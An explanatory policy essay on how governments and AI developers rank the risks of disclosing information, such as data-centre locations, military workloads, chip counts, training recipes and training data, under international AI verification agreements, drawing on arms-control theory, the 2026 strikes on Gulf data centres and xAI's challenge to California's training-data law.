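# Why governments and private AI developers rank disclosure risks differently

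## What does it mean to rank disclosure risks in AI verification?

States have begun to consider international agreements that would limit or oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such an agreement would need verification, which means parties checking that the others are keeping it, and every check reveals some information to someone. Disclosure risk is the harm a party expects if a given piece of information reaches a given audience. Both the states that sign and the private companies that own most of the chips and models involved would face such risks, but they fear different disclosures.

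A hypothetical inspection shows how a company and a government can rank disclosure risks differently. A data centre rents computing power to banks, a ride-hailing service and a company that trains AI models, and the host country's army runs intelligence analysis in one of its halls. An inspector arrives under an international agreement and asks how many AI chips the building holds, exactly where they are, and what they have been running for the past six months. The operator readily gives the chips' location but balks at sharing the workload log, because it shows who the customers are and how long the AI company spent on each stage of training. The defence ministry cares little about training stages, but it objects to revealing the chips' location, which would help an enemy plan a strike, and the log entries from the army's hall. Both are concerned about the chip count, the ministry because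 a rival could use it to estimate national capability, and the operator because a competitor could use it to estimate the operator's costs.

Existing proposals for international AI agreements include requests like these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports on the use of computing power, and three would have inspectors rerun workloads that the operator has declared. The mixed-use building is also realistic. On 1 March 2026, drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and several banks and the ride-hailing platform Careem reported outages (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Iranian state media claimed that the US military used AI systems hosted at the sites, and called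 them legitimate targets for that reason. The claim shows how an enemy may regard a commercial building with a military customer.

### Provers, Verifiers and tiers

The standard terms in the literature are Prover, for the party showing that it complies, and Verifier, for the party or body checking the claim. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put each state in both roles, proving its own compliance while checking that of its peers. In the invented case, the host state is the Prover, although the chips, the log and most of the secrets belong to a company.

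*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the Verifier's work into two goals: to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. Verification requires so much information because of the second goal, since a Prover can show that no forbidden project exists anywhere only by accounting for nearly everything else. Harack and colleagues note that the total stock of chips is useful here, because the more of it the Prover can account for, the less is left for a hidden project. The Verifier therefore wants a full count of chips, including those doing permitted work. It also needs some record of what the chips have been doing, because, as the research group Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about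 what it is computing.

A tiered regime is a verification system that sorts information or checks into levels, with stricter handling at each higher level. Much of the AI work so far grades the checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates ways of confirming a chip's location by how invasive they are. It rates on-site inspection as invasive and a video walkthrough directed by an auditor as relatively invasive. Timing the chip's responses to trusted landmark servers, which shows the maximum distance to the chip, is rated as not invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues do not yet consider the highest levels feasible.

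Deciding who may see each piece of information is a separate task. National chip totals might go to every member state, floor plans to a few vetted inspectors, and some items to nobody. Whoever makes these decisions needs each party's sensitivity ranking, which orders pieces of information from most to least harmful to reveal.

### What there is to disclose

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. The data are the text and other media the model learns from, the algorithms are the code that defines how data turn into a useful model, and compute means both the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation done on them. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour, and inference is the use of the model to do work. The training recipe is the architecture,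 algorithms, settings and order of steps used to train the model. A rival that steals the weights has the model immediately, while a rival that steals the recipe must first find its own data and compute, but the recipe may then help it build the next model too.

Most proposals start from chips because compute is the physical one of these inputs. But inspectors enforcing rules about what the chips may do soon have to examine the other inputs too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a check in which inspectors would receive training runs with all the code used and look for novel methods, which would expose how the developer trains its models. It also discusses having inspectors review the training data, which would expose the data's sources.

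Ten kinds of information cover most of what an AI agreement might expose. The order in the table is not a ranking.

| | Kind of information | What it covers | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre location and layout | Sites, halls, power and cooling equipment | Chip location registry; on-site inspection |
| 2 | Chip counts | Number and type of AI chips, by site, owner or country | Tracking of chip production; chip registry |
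| 3 | Military and intelligence workloads | What armed forces and intelligence services run, and how much | Compute usage reports; rerunning of declared workloads |
| 4 | Measured capabilities of unreleased models | Test results, including results on dangerous skills | Required tests before deployment |
| 5 | Model weights | The model itself | Tests that need a copy of the model |
| 6 | Training recipe | Architecture, algorithms, settings, order of steps | Review of training code |
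| 7 | Training-data sources | Where the data came from and on what legal basis | Review of training data |
| 8 | Safety incidents and internal risk assessments | Accidents, near misses, the developer's own view of its dangers | Staff interviews; whistleblower programmes |
| 9 | Customers, costs and product plans | Who buys, what it costs, what comes next | Customer-identity rules for compute providers; usage reports |
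| 10 | Security measures and weaknesses | Guards, network defences, known gaps | On-site inspection; monitoring devices on chips and networks |

Layout belongs beside location because an attacker wants to know more than where a data centre is. Data centres are fixed installations, and damage to power distribution or cooling can disable one even if its servers survive, as Mint's *Decoded* explains in its account of the Ukrainian strikes on three Yandex data centres in October 2026. A single check can also expose information in several rows, since an inspector who walks through a hall to count chips sees the cooling plant and the locks too.

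### Putting a number on disclosure risk

For a party $k$ and an item of information $i$, define the disclosure risk as

$$R_k(i)=\sum_{a} p_a(i)\,h_{k,a}(i)$$

The sum runs over audiences $a$: a rival state, a rival firm, a regulator, a court, and the public. The term $p_a(i)$ is the probability that audience $a$ obtains the item, and $h_{k,a}(i)$ is the added harm to party $k$ if it does, so an audience that already has the information contributes nothing. Sorting the items by $R_k$ gives party $k$'s sensitivity ranking.

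In a hypothetical example, only two audiences matter for a developer's list of training-data sources, a court hearing a copyright claim (harm 80 on a scale from 0 to 100) and a rival firm (harm 20). Under a closed inspection, the court has a 1% chance of obtaining the list and the rival a 5% chance, so the risk is 0.01 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.8. If the inspector instead files the list with a regulator whose records a court can demand, and the court's chance rises to 50%, the risk becomes 0.5 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 41. If the developer's chip count has a risk of 10 in both arrangements, the data sources move from below it in the ranking to above it, even though only the court's access has changed. Calling an item "highly sensitive" is therefore incomplete without saying who might see it.

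The formula treats items one at a time, so it omits the extra damage that a floor plan and a list of security gaps can do when disclosed together. It also uses averages, which don't reflect how differently organisations tolerate rare disasters. A defence ministry may refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster that an insurer would cover for a premium.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a theory of disclosure to a rival state that checks compliance. They ask why states keep arming when a deal to stop would save both sides money. They attribute this to a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to prove compliance can also make the inspected state less secure. In their account, the tradeoff explains why states refuse inspections that could dispel fears of secret cheating, the usual explanation for continued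 arming. A workable deal must reveal enough for the Verifier to catch cheating, but not so much that the Verifier would do better to attack or out-arm the state it has just inspected.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a bargaining model. State B might arm, and state A might monitor it. In each period they divide a prize worth 1, and each discounts the next period by a factor $\delta$ below 1, so that lasting peace is worth $1/(1-\delta)$ in total. Arming costs B an amount $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. Success is visible to everyone. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability $\tau_o$ when B is open to monitoring. The first condition for a deal with inspections is

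$$\delta\left[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)\right]S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\left[W_n^B-V_p^B\right]$$

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that arming works, times the gain from conflict as a newly armed state ($W_n^B$) over what B gets as punishment ($V_p^B$), minus the cost. The left side is $S$, the surplus that the deal creates over the punishment outcome and that A can use to reward B, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. Better monitoring raises the left side, so B would cheat below some minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

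The second condition is

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\left[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B\right]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

Here $W_o^A$ is what A can expect from a conflict with B after B has opened up, and $V_c^B$ is what B gets without a deal if its arming fails. The left side adds what A could get by leaving the deal and exploiting what it has learned to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If this sum exceeds the total value of peace, no division of the benefits keeps both in the deal. Inspections that reveal more militarily useful information raise $W_o^A$, and this sets a ceiling on openness, called the security requirement. When unilateral intelligence is too weak to support a deal by itself, a deal exists only if the floor on openness is at or below this ceiling.

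Surprisingly, the only obstacle to a deal in this model is the militarily useful information that monitoring reveals beyond compliance. If monitoring revealed no such information, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could become more transparent.

Harack and colleagues argue that the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how specific the revealed information is, and what unilateral monitoring already shows. Iraq after the Gulf War is the standard example of sensitivity. The office responsible for hiding its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would have learned how to get at him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. The explanation that it did so to protect Saddam relies heavily on work by the scholar Gregory Koblentz,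 but recordings of Saddam's meetings support it. It replaces an older view that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman describe such secrets as "colocated" with what is being inspected, and the army's hall in the hypothetical data centre has the same problem.

More specific inspections saved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American planners dropped "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which neither side would accept in the end, and devised a sensor for one Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims for something similar in computing. The Verifier records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the Prover later shows that its declared workloads match the fingerprints.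 In the formula, a more specific check lowers the probability that the Verifier obtains items it does not need.

A disclosure does less harm when rivals already know much of what it reveals. Britain, France and the United States could accept limits on battleships between the wars without inspections, since nobody could hide a battleship under construction for long. With AI chips, outsiders know more about who owns them than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so an intelligence agency presumably knows more. Even so, a rival state would learn less from a company's total chip count than from a full list of its sites.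 It would learn still more from the workload log, because satellites can show a data centre's rough scale but not what its chips are computing. Better sensors alone will not remove the risks of disclosure. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, and so make transparency a greater security risk.

A trusted third party could in principle avoid the tradeoff by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state complies. But Coe and Vaynman point out that the rival may penetrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. In the formula, the rival's probability of obtaining the information therefore stays above zero even when the rival is not a listed recipient.

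The theory barely covers companies. Coe and Vaynman expect a mild tradeoff where civilian firms own the inspected sites, because those sites hold few military secrets, but they hold nearly everything the firm wants to protect. Harack and colleagues acknowledge a similar tradeoff for corporate secrets but mostly set it aside, reasoning that a mechanism able to reassure armies and intelligence agencies can likely protect commercial information in most cases. That is plausible for foreign inspectors, but weaker for audiences that armies don't worry about, such as the developer's own regulator or a domestic court. A scheme could keep every secret from foreign spies and still leave a file on training data that the regulator or court can open.

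## What do governments most want to keep secret about AI?

No government publishes a ranking of the AI information it considers most sensitive, so outsiders have to infer one from what states exempt from their AI laws, what they have stopped publishing, and what they have kept inspectors away from in other fields. Governments appear most concerned to protect military and intelligence uses, accurate estimates of national capability, and information that helps an enemy choose targets. There is reasonable evidence for each concern but little for any fixed order among them, partly because the order depends on a state's position.

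### Military and intelligence uses

A workload log can reveal plans even if it contains no classified documents. If an army's image-analysis jobs triple in a week and most of them use pictures of one border, anyone who reads the log learns where the army is looking, and perhaps when it expects to move. The log can also reveal an intelligence agency's methods, for example by listing a sequence of jobs that transcribe intercepted calls, translate them and search them with a language model. It may also name the models in use. An enemy who knows which model an army depends on can study that model's mistakes, try to corrupt its updates or put pressure on the company that supplies it.

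Disclosure to a supplier or the public can also do harm. The Israeli intelligence unit 8200 reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis. Microsoft cut the unit's access in autumn 2025, after press reports about the surveillance. In the United States, the Trump administration classified the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, yet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the armed forces would keep using its Claude models for up to six months. The delay suggests that the armed forces depended on the models and could not easily drop them at once.

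Some of the military's dependence on commercial cloud computing is already public. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on the public cloud, and that Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. The details remain secret: which buildings house the computing, how much of it these systems use, and when. Compute usage reports would include much of this information.

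The main European rules on AI exclude military uses. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. If a system has both military and civilian uses, the Act still applies to the civilian ones. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence entirely. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.

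These exclusions are weaker evidence of fear than they look. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute already put national defence outside its remit. Both AI texts would probably have contained similar clauses whatever governments thought about AI, and neither provides for foreign inspections. The exclusions do show where negotiators are likely to start. Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for sensitive work and a treaty has to govern that work in detail. They expect that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

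Governments may want to hide information that could endanger their leader, as Saddam Hussein did in Gregory Koblentz's account of Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors. Iraq fought especially hard over eight "presidential sites", and in February 1998 it agreed to admit inspectors to them only if diplomats came too. That December, within a day of the inspectors' departure, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The targets included the units that guarded Saddam, which the inspectors had been investigating. The overlap doesn't prove that the planners used the inspectors' findings, but a government in Saddam's position would assume that they had. An AI inspection would raise the same fear wherever the chips to be counted share a building with a leader's security service or a nuclear command.

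### Estimates of national capability

If a country has fewer chips than a rival believed, disclosing the number reveals weakness, and the rival may push harder in a crisis. Disclosure can also end a useful bluff. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles in the late 1950s, until American satellite photographs showed that he had only a handful. In October 1961 a senior US defence official announced that the United States was ahead. Historians often explain Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year partly as an attempt to close the gap, so the disclosure may have made the weaker side more reckless.

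Governments may also want to hide a large lead in AI. A country that reveals one gives its rivals a reason to spend more, spy more, or restrict the chips and tools they sell to it. In the extreme case, a rival might attack its data centres before the lead becomes decisive. The country also loses the advantage of surprise.

China's secrecy about its supercomputers is some evidence of this motive. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers using results that their owners submit voluntarily. China had more machines on it than any other country in the late 2010s, but Chinese centres then stopped submitting their newest leading machines. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for work on a new Sunway machine that was not on the list. Specialists outside China usually attribute the missing submissions to American export controls. In April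 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, citing their military work, and a high place on a public list might have drawn more restrictions.

That explanation is inferred from timing, and scientific supercomputers are only a rough stand-in for AI data centres. The secrecy was also partial, since outsiders could estimate the Sunway machine's speed from the team's scientific papers, though the missing entry left them without an official figure. China seems to have worried more about what it would publicly confirm than about what specialists knew.

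When strong countries keep their capacity secret, they also protect weak ones. Suppose a country's capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and rivals guess 50 for any country that publishes nothing. If every country wanted to look strong, those above 50 would publish. Rivals would then guess 25 for the rest, so those above 25 would publish, and so on until rivals assumed that any silent country had a capacity close to zero. Economists call this unravelling. It stops when some strong countries have their own reasons to stay silent, because rivals can then no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness. A treaty that requires every member to declare its total capacity removes this protection. The countries that lose most are those whose true capacity is far above or below what rivals had guessed.

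Some governments, however, advertise their AI capacity. The United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus during President Trump's visit in 2025, and a large figure helps to attract investors and customers. A government can publicize its planned electrical power and still keep secret how good its country's unreleased models are and how much of its computing the army uses, since outsiders can infer little about either from the power figure.

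### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The targeting concern has stronger evidence than the others, because states have begun attacking data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran attacked sites run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to RUSI, this was the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. AWS said that drones directly hit the two damaged sites in the UAE and landed near the damaged site in Bahrain (WTOP News, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

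AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more data centres, so that the others can take over if one fails. The drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, and the third kept running with some services affected, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The strikes disrupted rented servers, storage and databases in both the UAE and Bahrain.

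The long-term damage was worse than the first reports suggested. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the region failed, but others did not recover everything. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent data loss in both countries.

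AWS confirmed all this damage. Iran's claim about a later attack is much less certain. On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that nobody could independently verify this at the time. Nine days later, The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reported that satellite images supported the claim. The Bahrain region had been unavailable since April, so even a successful strike would not explain the original loss of service.

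Iran's motive is also unconfirmed. State television said that the IRGC had struck in March to find out how the data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security finds it unclear how bombing a building would reveal that. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the sites in the UAE, but highly unlikely that it knew whether Israel or the United States ran military workloads there. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare off investors in the Gulf, disrupt daily life, and see whether the damage visibly affected enemy forces. After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the IRGC's list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The list identified targets by company, without the need to show what any particular building was doing.

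Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres. Russian strikes in late September disrupted television and internet access in Ukraine. The Iranian news agency Mehr News reports in *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* ("War over processing power") that the Russian defence ministry claimed the sites processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Mint reports that the data centres Ukraine struck in October, which belonged to the Russian technology company Yandex, housed three supercomputers with American Nvidia A100 chips. Export restrictions make those chips hard for Russia to replace. An attacker would therefore find a list of the buildings that held a country's scarcest chips more useful than a list of addresses alone.

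### Are data centres lawful targets?

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Just Security explains that Amazon's contracts with the US military do not settle whether one of its buildings qualifies, because that particular building must serve the military or be about to. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian.

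No public evidence shows that any army used the Gulf sites. US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or firmly expected military use, but that public information is not enough to determine whether they had any.

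The lawyers also disagree about buildings with both military and civilian tenants. The United States and Israel hold that if a building is indivisible, a qualifying military use makes all of it a target, and the attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh the harm to those servers against the military advantage and consider narrower means, such as a cyber operation against the military's servers alone. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable physical harm to people outside the building, for example if a hospital loses an essential service.

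Iranian commentators take a broad view of which data centres are legitimate targets. Mehr News' *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure") argues that a data centre serving both the economy and the military loses the immunity of a civilian facility. Mehr's article on processing power calls Iran's strikes legitimate because the sites supported American operations, but accepts that military importance does not justify attacking every data centre. RUSI argues that even if the sites did run American or Israeli military work, disrupting that work would not necessarily have justified the civilian harm.

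This dispute makes a workload log more dangerous for the inspected state. An entry showing that an army's jobs run in one hall is evidence of an effective contribution to military action, and under the American view it could expose the whole building to attack. A log without military entries could instead remove doubt that a site is purely civilian, so the owner might gain from disclosing it, at least if the likely attacker respects the law. The IRGC's list of companies suggests that such a log would not deter some attackers.

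Governments could reduce the problem by keeping military work in separate buildings. The law already requires them to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attack, and South Korea, for instance, keeps sensitive defence data in a dedicated centre. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Inspectors could then count a company's chips without going near military equipment. But separation also lets an attacker identify the most important building, and some governments don't want to give up commercial clouds. Israel argues that these clouds provide capabilities, including advanced AI chips, that government data centres cannot match.

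### What satellites and permits already reveal

One objection is that governments cannot keep data centres secret anyway. Mike Chapple, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that these massive facilities are hard to hide. Construction is visible from space, companies announce their investments, and permits for backup generators can list their number and size. Mehr's survey of the Gulf shows how much is public about American technology projects in the UAE, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, including partners, some of the sums invested and, for the largest project, the planned capacity and approximate location.

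For some sites the objection holds, because the rival would learn nothing new from a declaration. One example is Stargate UAE, the first 1-gigawatt phase of the UAE's campus. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the site and included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the complex is where the map showed it, near an air base that hosts American troops. The location had not been public, but Iran already knew it, so hiding it from an inspectorate would protect the site only from other attackers.

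The objection works much less well for what happens inside the building.

| | What outsiders can often learn | What a declaration or inspection could add |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Large buildings and construction sites | Small, disguised or underground sites |
| Power and cooling | Outdoor equipment; figures in permits | Which halls each unit supplies; fuel reserves; weak points |
| Internal layout | The outline of the building | Where the chips, controls and sensitive halls are |
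| Chips | A rough range, from the power supply | Exact number and type |
| Tenants | Customers that have announced themselves | Unannounced customers, including armed forces |
| Workloads | Very little | What ran, when and for whom |

RUSI stresses the last two rows. Large cloud companies do not publish their full client lists or where they run each client's work, and they can move that work between buildings and regions with little interruption. Even an attacker with excellent imagery would struggle to tell which site an army was using on a given day. Backup power is partly visible, since satellites can photograph the generators outside a building, but imagery cannot show how long their fuel will last or which single failure would stop the cooling.

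A complete list of locations also shows a rival which sites it had missed. Suppose a state has 20 sites and its rival has found 17. Declaring all 20 reveals only three new sites, but those three carry most of the risk if the state chose them for its most sensitive work. The state usually doesn't know which 17 its rival has found, so it has reason to guard all 20. Such gaps are plausible because public researchers have matched few of the world's frontier AI chips to specific buildings.

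The Gulf strikes may make imagery less useful. Several people familiar with the UAE's plans told Reuters that the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, and that officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned. If the sources are right, the UAE will have more sites to declare, and more of them will be hard to see from above. Harack and colleagues already assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres, which would require a treaty to cover small sites too. Dispersing computing to survive an attack therefore makes a state's list of locations more valuable to both inspectors and attackers.

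### Leaders, followers and hosts

A state that leads in AI probably most wants to hide its military workloads and what its unreleased models can do. Its rivals already know it has many chips, so they would learn little from the total, but details of how its military uses AI could help them catch up or find a defence.

States that are behind in AI have more to fear from an accurate total of their computing capacity, but what they most want to hide depends on their circumstances. A state that depends on rivals for chips may hide its progress to avoid new export controls, as China appears to have done with its supercomputers. A state that cannot replace its chips, like Russia, has more to lose from each strike, so it has more reason to hide where its large clusters are. A state with little computing capacity and no powerful enemy may not mind disclosing its total or its locations, particularly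 if declaring its capacity helps it attract investment.

A government that hosts foreign data centres may not control who owns them or which army rents space in them, yet either can make the buildings targets. The UAE publicised the size of its campus, so it is probably more concerned about revealing locations, physical defences and foreign military tenants. Hosts also have a commercial reputation to protect. Daniel Benaim, a former US official, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long sold themselves as safe havens. An inspection report on a site's weaknesses could frighten investors even if no enemy ever used it.

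A host may also know less about these buildings than the foreign company that runs them. RUSI argues that most states don't know in detail which critical services depend on which large cloud facilities, or where those facilities are. Such a host would have to get the information from the company before it could declare anything to an inspectorate or decide what to withhold.

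## What do AI developers most want to keep secret?

AI companies don't publish sensitivity rankings either, but their conduct provides more evidence than governments' does. They decide what to reveal about each new model, fight some disclosure laws in court while complying with others, and pay to settle lawsuits. This suggests that developers guard their training recipes and the details of their training data most closely. Internal records of incidents and risks probably come next, ahead of costs, customers and product plans. Developers worry much less about their total number of chips and their models' test scores, which they often advertise.

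### What developers leave out

The broadest evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Companies earned a point for each of 100 indicators on which they disclosed enough. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing and methods (34 indicators); the model and its release (30); and how people use it and how the company handles problems (36). The companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

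The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how customers use the models, and the models' effects on the economy. They were more willing to publish the results of capability and risk tests, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This makes the scores harder to trust, because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

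The average score was 58 a year earlier, but the drop probably overstates the increase in secrecy. The researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the index. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of them a year later, when it still had one of the three highest scores.

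A low score doesn't prove that a company fears disclosure. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the rest, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13. In 2024, when the researchers first asked for such reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several revealed their training compute for the first time. So some of the earlier silence came from a lack of effort or pressure. Lawsuits are better evidence of what a company wants to hide, because they cost money and attract attention.

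### How a training recipe loses its value

Much of the money spent developing a training recipe goes to experiments that fail. To find the best of twenty ways to mix its data, a developer may have to train twenty small models, but a rival that learns the answer needs to train only one. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on the final training run. A rival with the recipe, similar data and similar chips could build a comparable model for about $100 million, a tenth of what the developer spent.

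These figures are invented, but developers do distinguish between the cost of the final training run and the cost of the research that led to it. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the final training of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, it stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A copier would pay more than the cost of the final run, because a written recipe leaves out much of the engineers' skill, but would still avoid most of the cost of the earlier work.

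Inspectors could learn part of a developer's training recipe without reading any code. Suppose a workload log shows that the developer used 50,000 chips for 90 days. That is 108 million chip-hours, or $216 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If the log also separates the first 70 days of training on broad data from the last 20 days of refinement by trial and error, a rival who saw it would learn how the developer divides its computing time. The rival could then skip the experiments the developer ran to find that division.

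A developer can't recover an idea once a rival has learned it, whereas it can change a leaked password. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that an idea also loses its trade secret protection once the public knows it. The developer may be able to sue the person who leaked the idea, but it would struggle to prove that a rival's next model relied on the leak.

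### Training data as a trade secret

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law on training data, is the clearest case of a developer fighting disclosure. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering at least 12 topics, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. The law exempts models built only for national security, but Hattingh points out that it has no exception for trade secrets. So California's legislators protected the information that governments guard most closely but gave developers no equivalent protection.

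xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and the methods for cleaning them. They also described how rivals would use each one. A rival that knew the sources would acquire whatever it lacked. The sizes would help it find gaps in its own data, and the cleaning methods would show what xAI thinks makes data useful. The lawyers gave the example of a developer training a model on legal texts. Everyone knows to use the courts' own websites, but a developer that also uses a less obvious source may gain an advantage.

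On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while xAI's case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on compelled speech, but that was not enough to block the law. xAI also called the term "dataset" unclear, but the judge noted that it had used the word throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty.

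xAI appealed. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The March ruling shows that a developer can claim secrecy for a whole category of information without showing that anything in it is unusual. It leaves open whether xAI has valuable secrets, since a company can't describe a secret in a public filing without giving it away. xAI's lawyers listed its precautions: staff sign confidentiality agreements, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project no longer requires it. Such precautions are costly, so they suggest that the data matters to xAI. But trade-secret law protects only information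 that its owner has tried to keep secret, so a company has a legal reason to take these precautions and point to them in court.

Developers seem willing to publish broad descriptions of their data, but they protect the exact list of sources, the proportions in which they mix them, and the methods they use to select and clean the data. Hattingh argues that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how the filter works. OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries under the law. xAI itself posted a limited summary the day after it sued, and said the summary gave away no trade secrets.

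The European Union's rules let developers keep much of this detail secret. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they copied from, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers can omit individual works, the remaining domains, the exact size of the data, and the names of publishers that license material to them privately.

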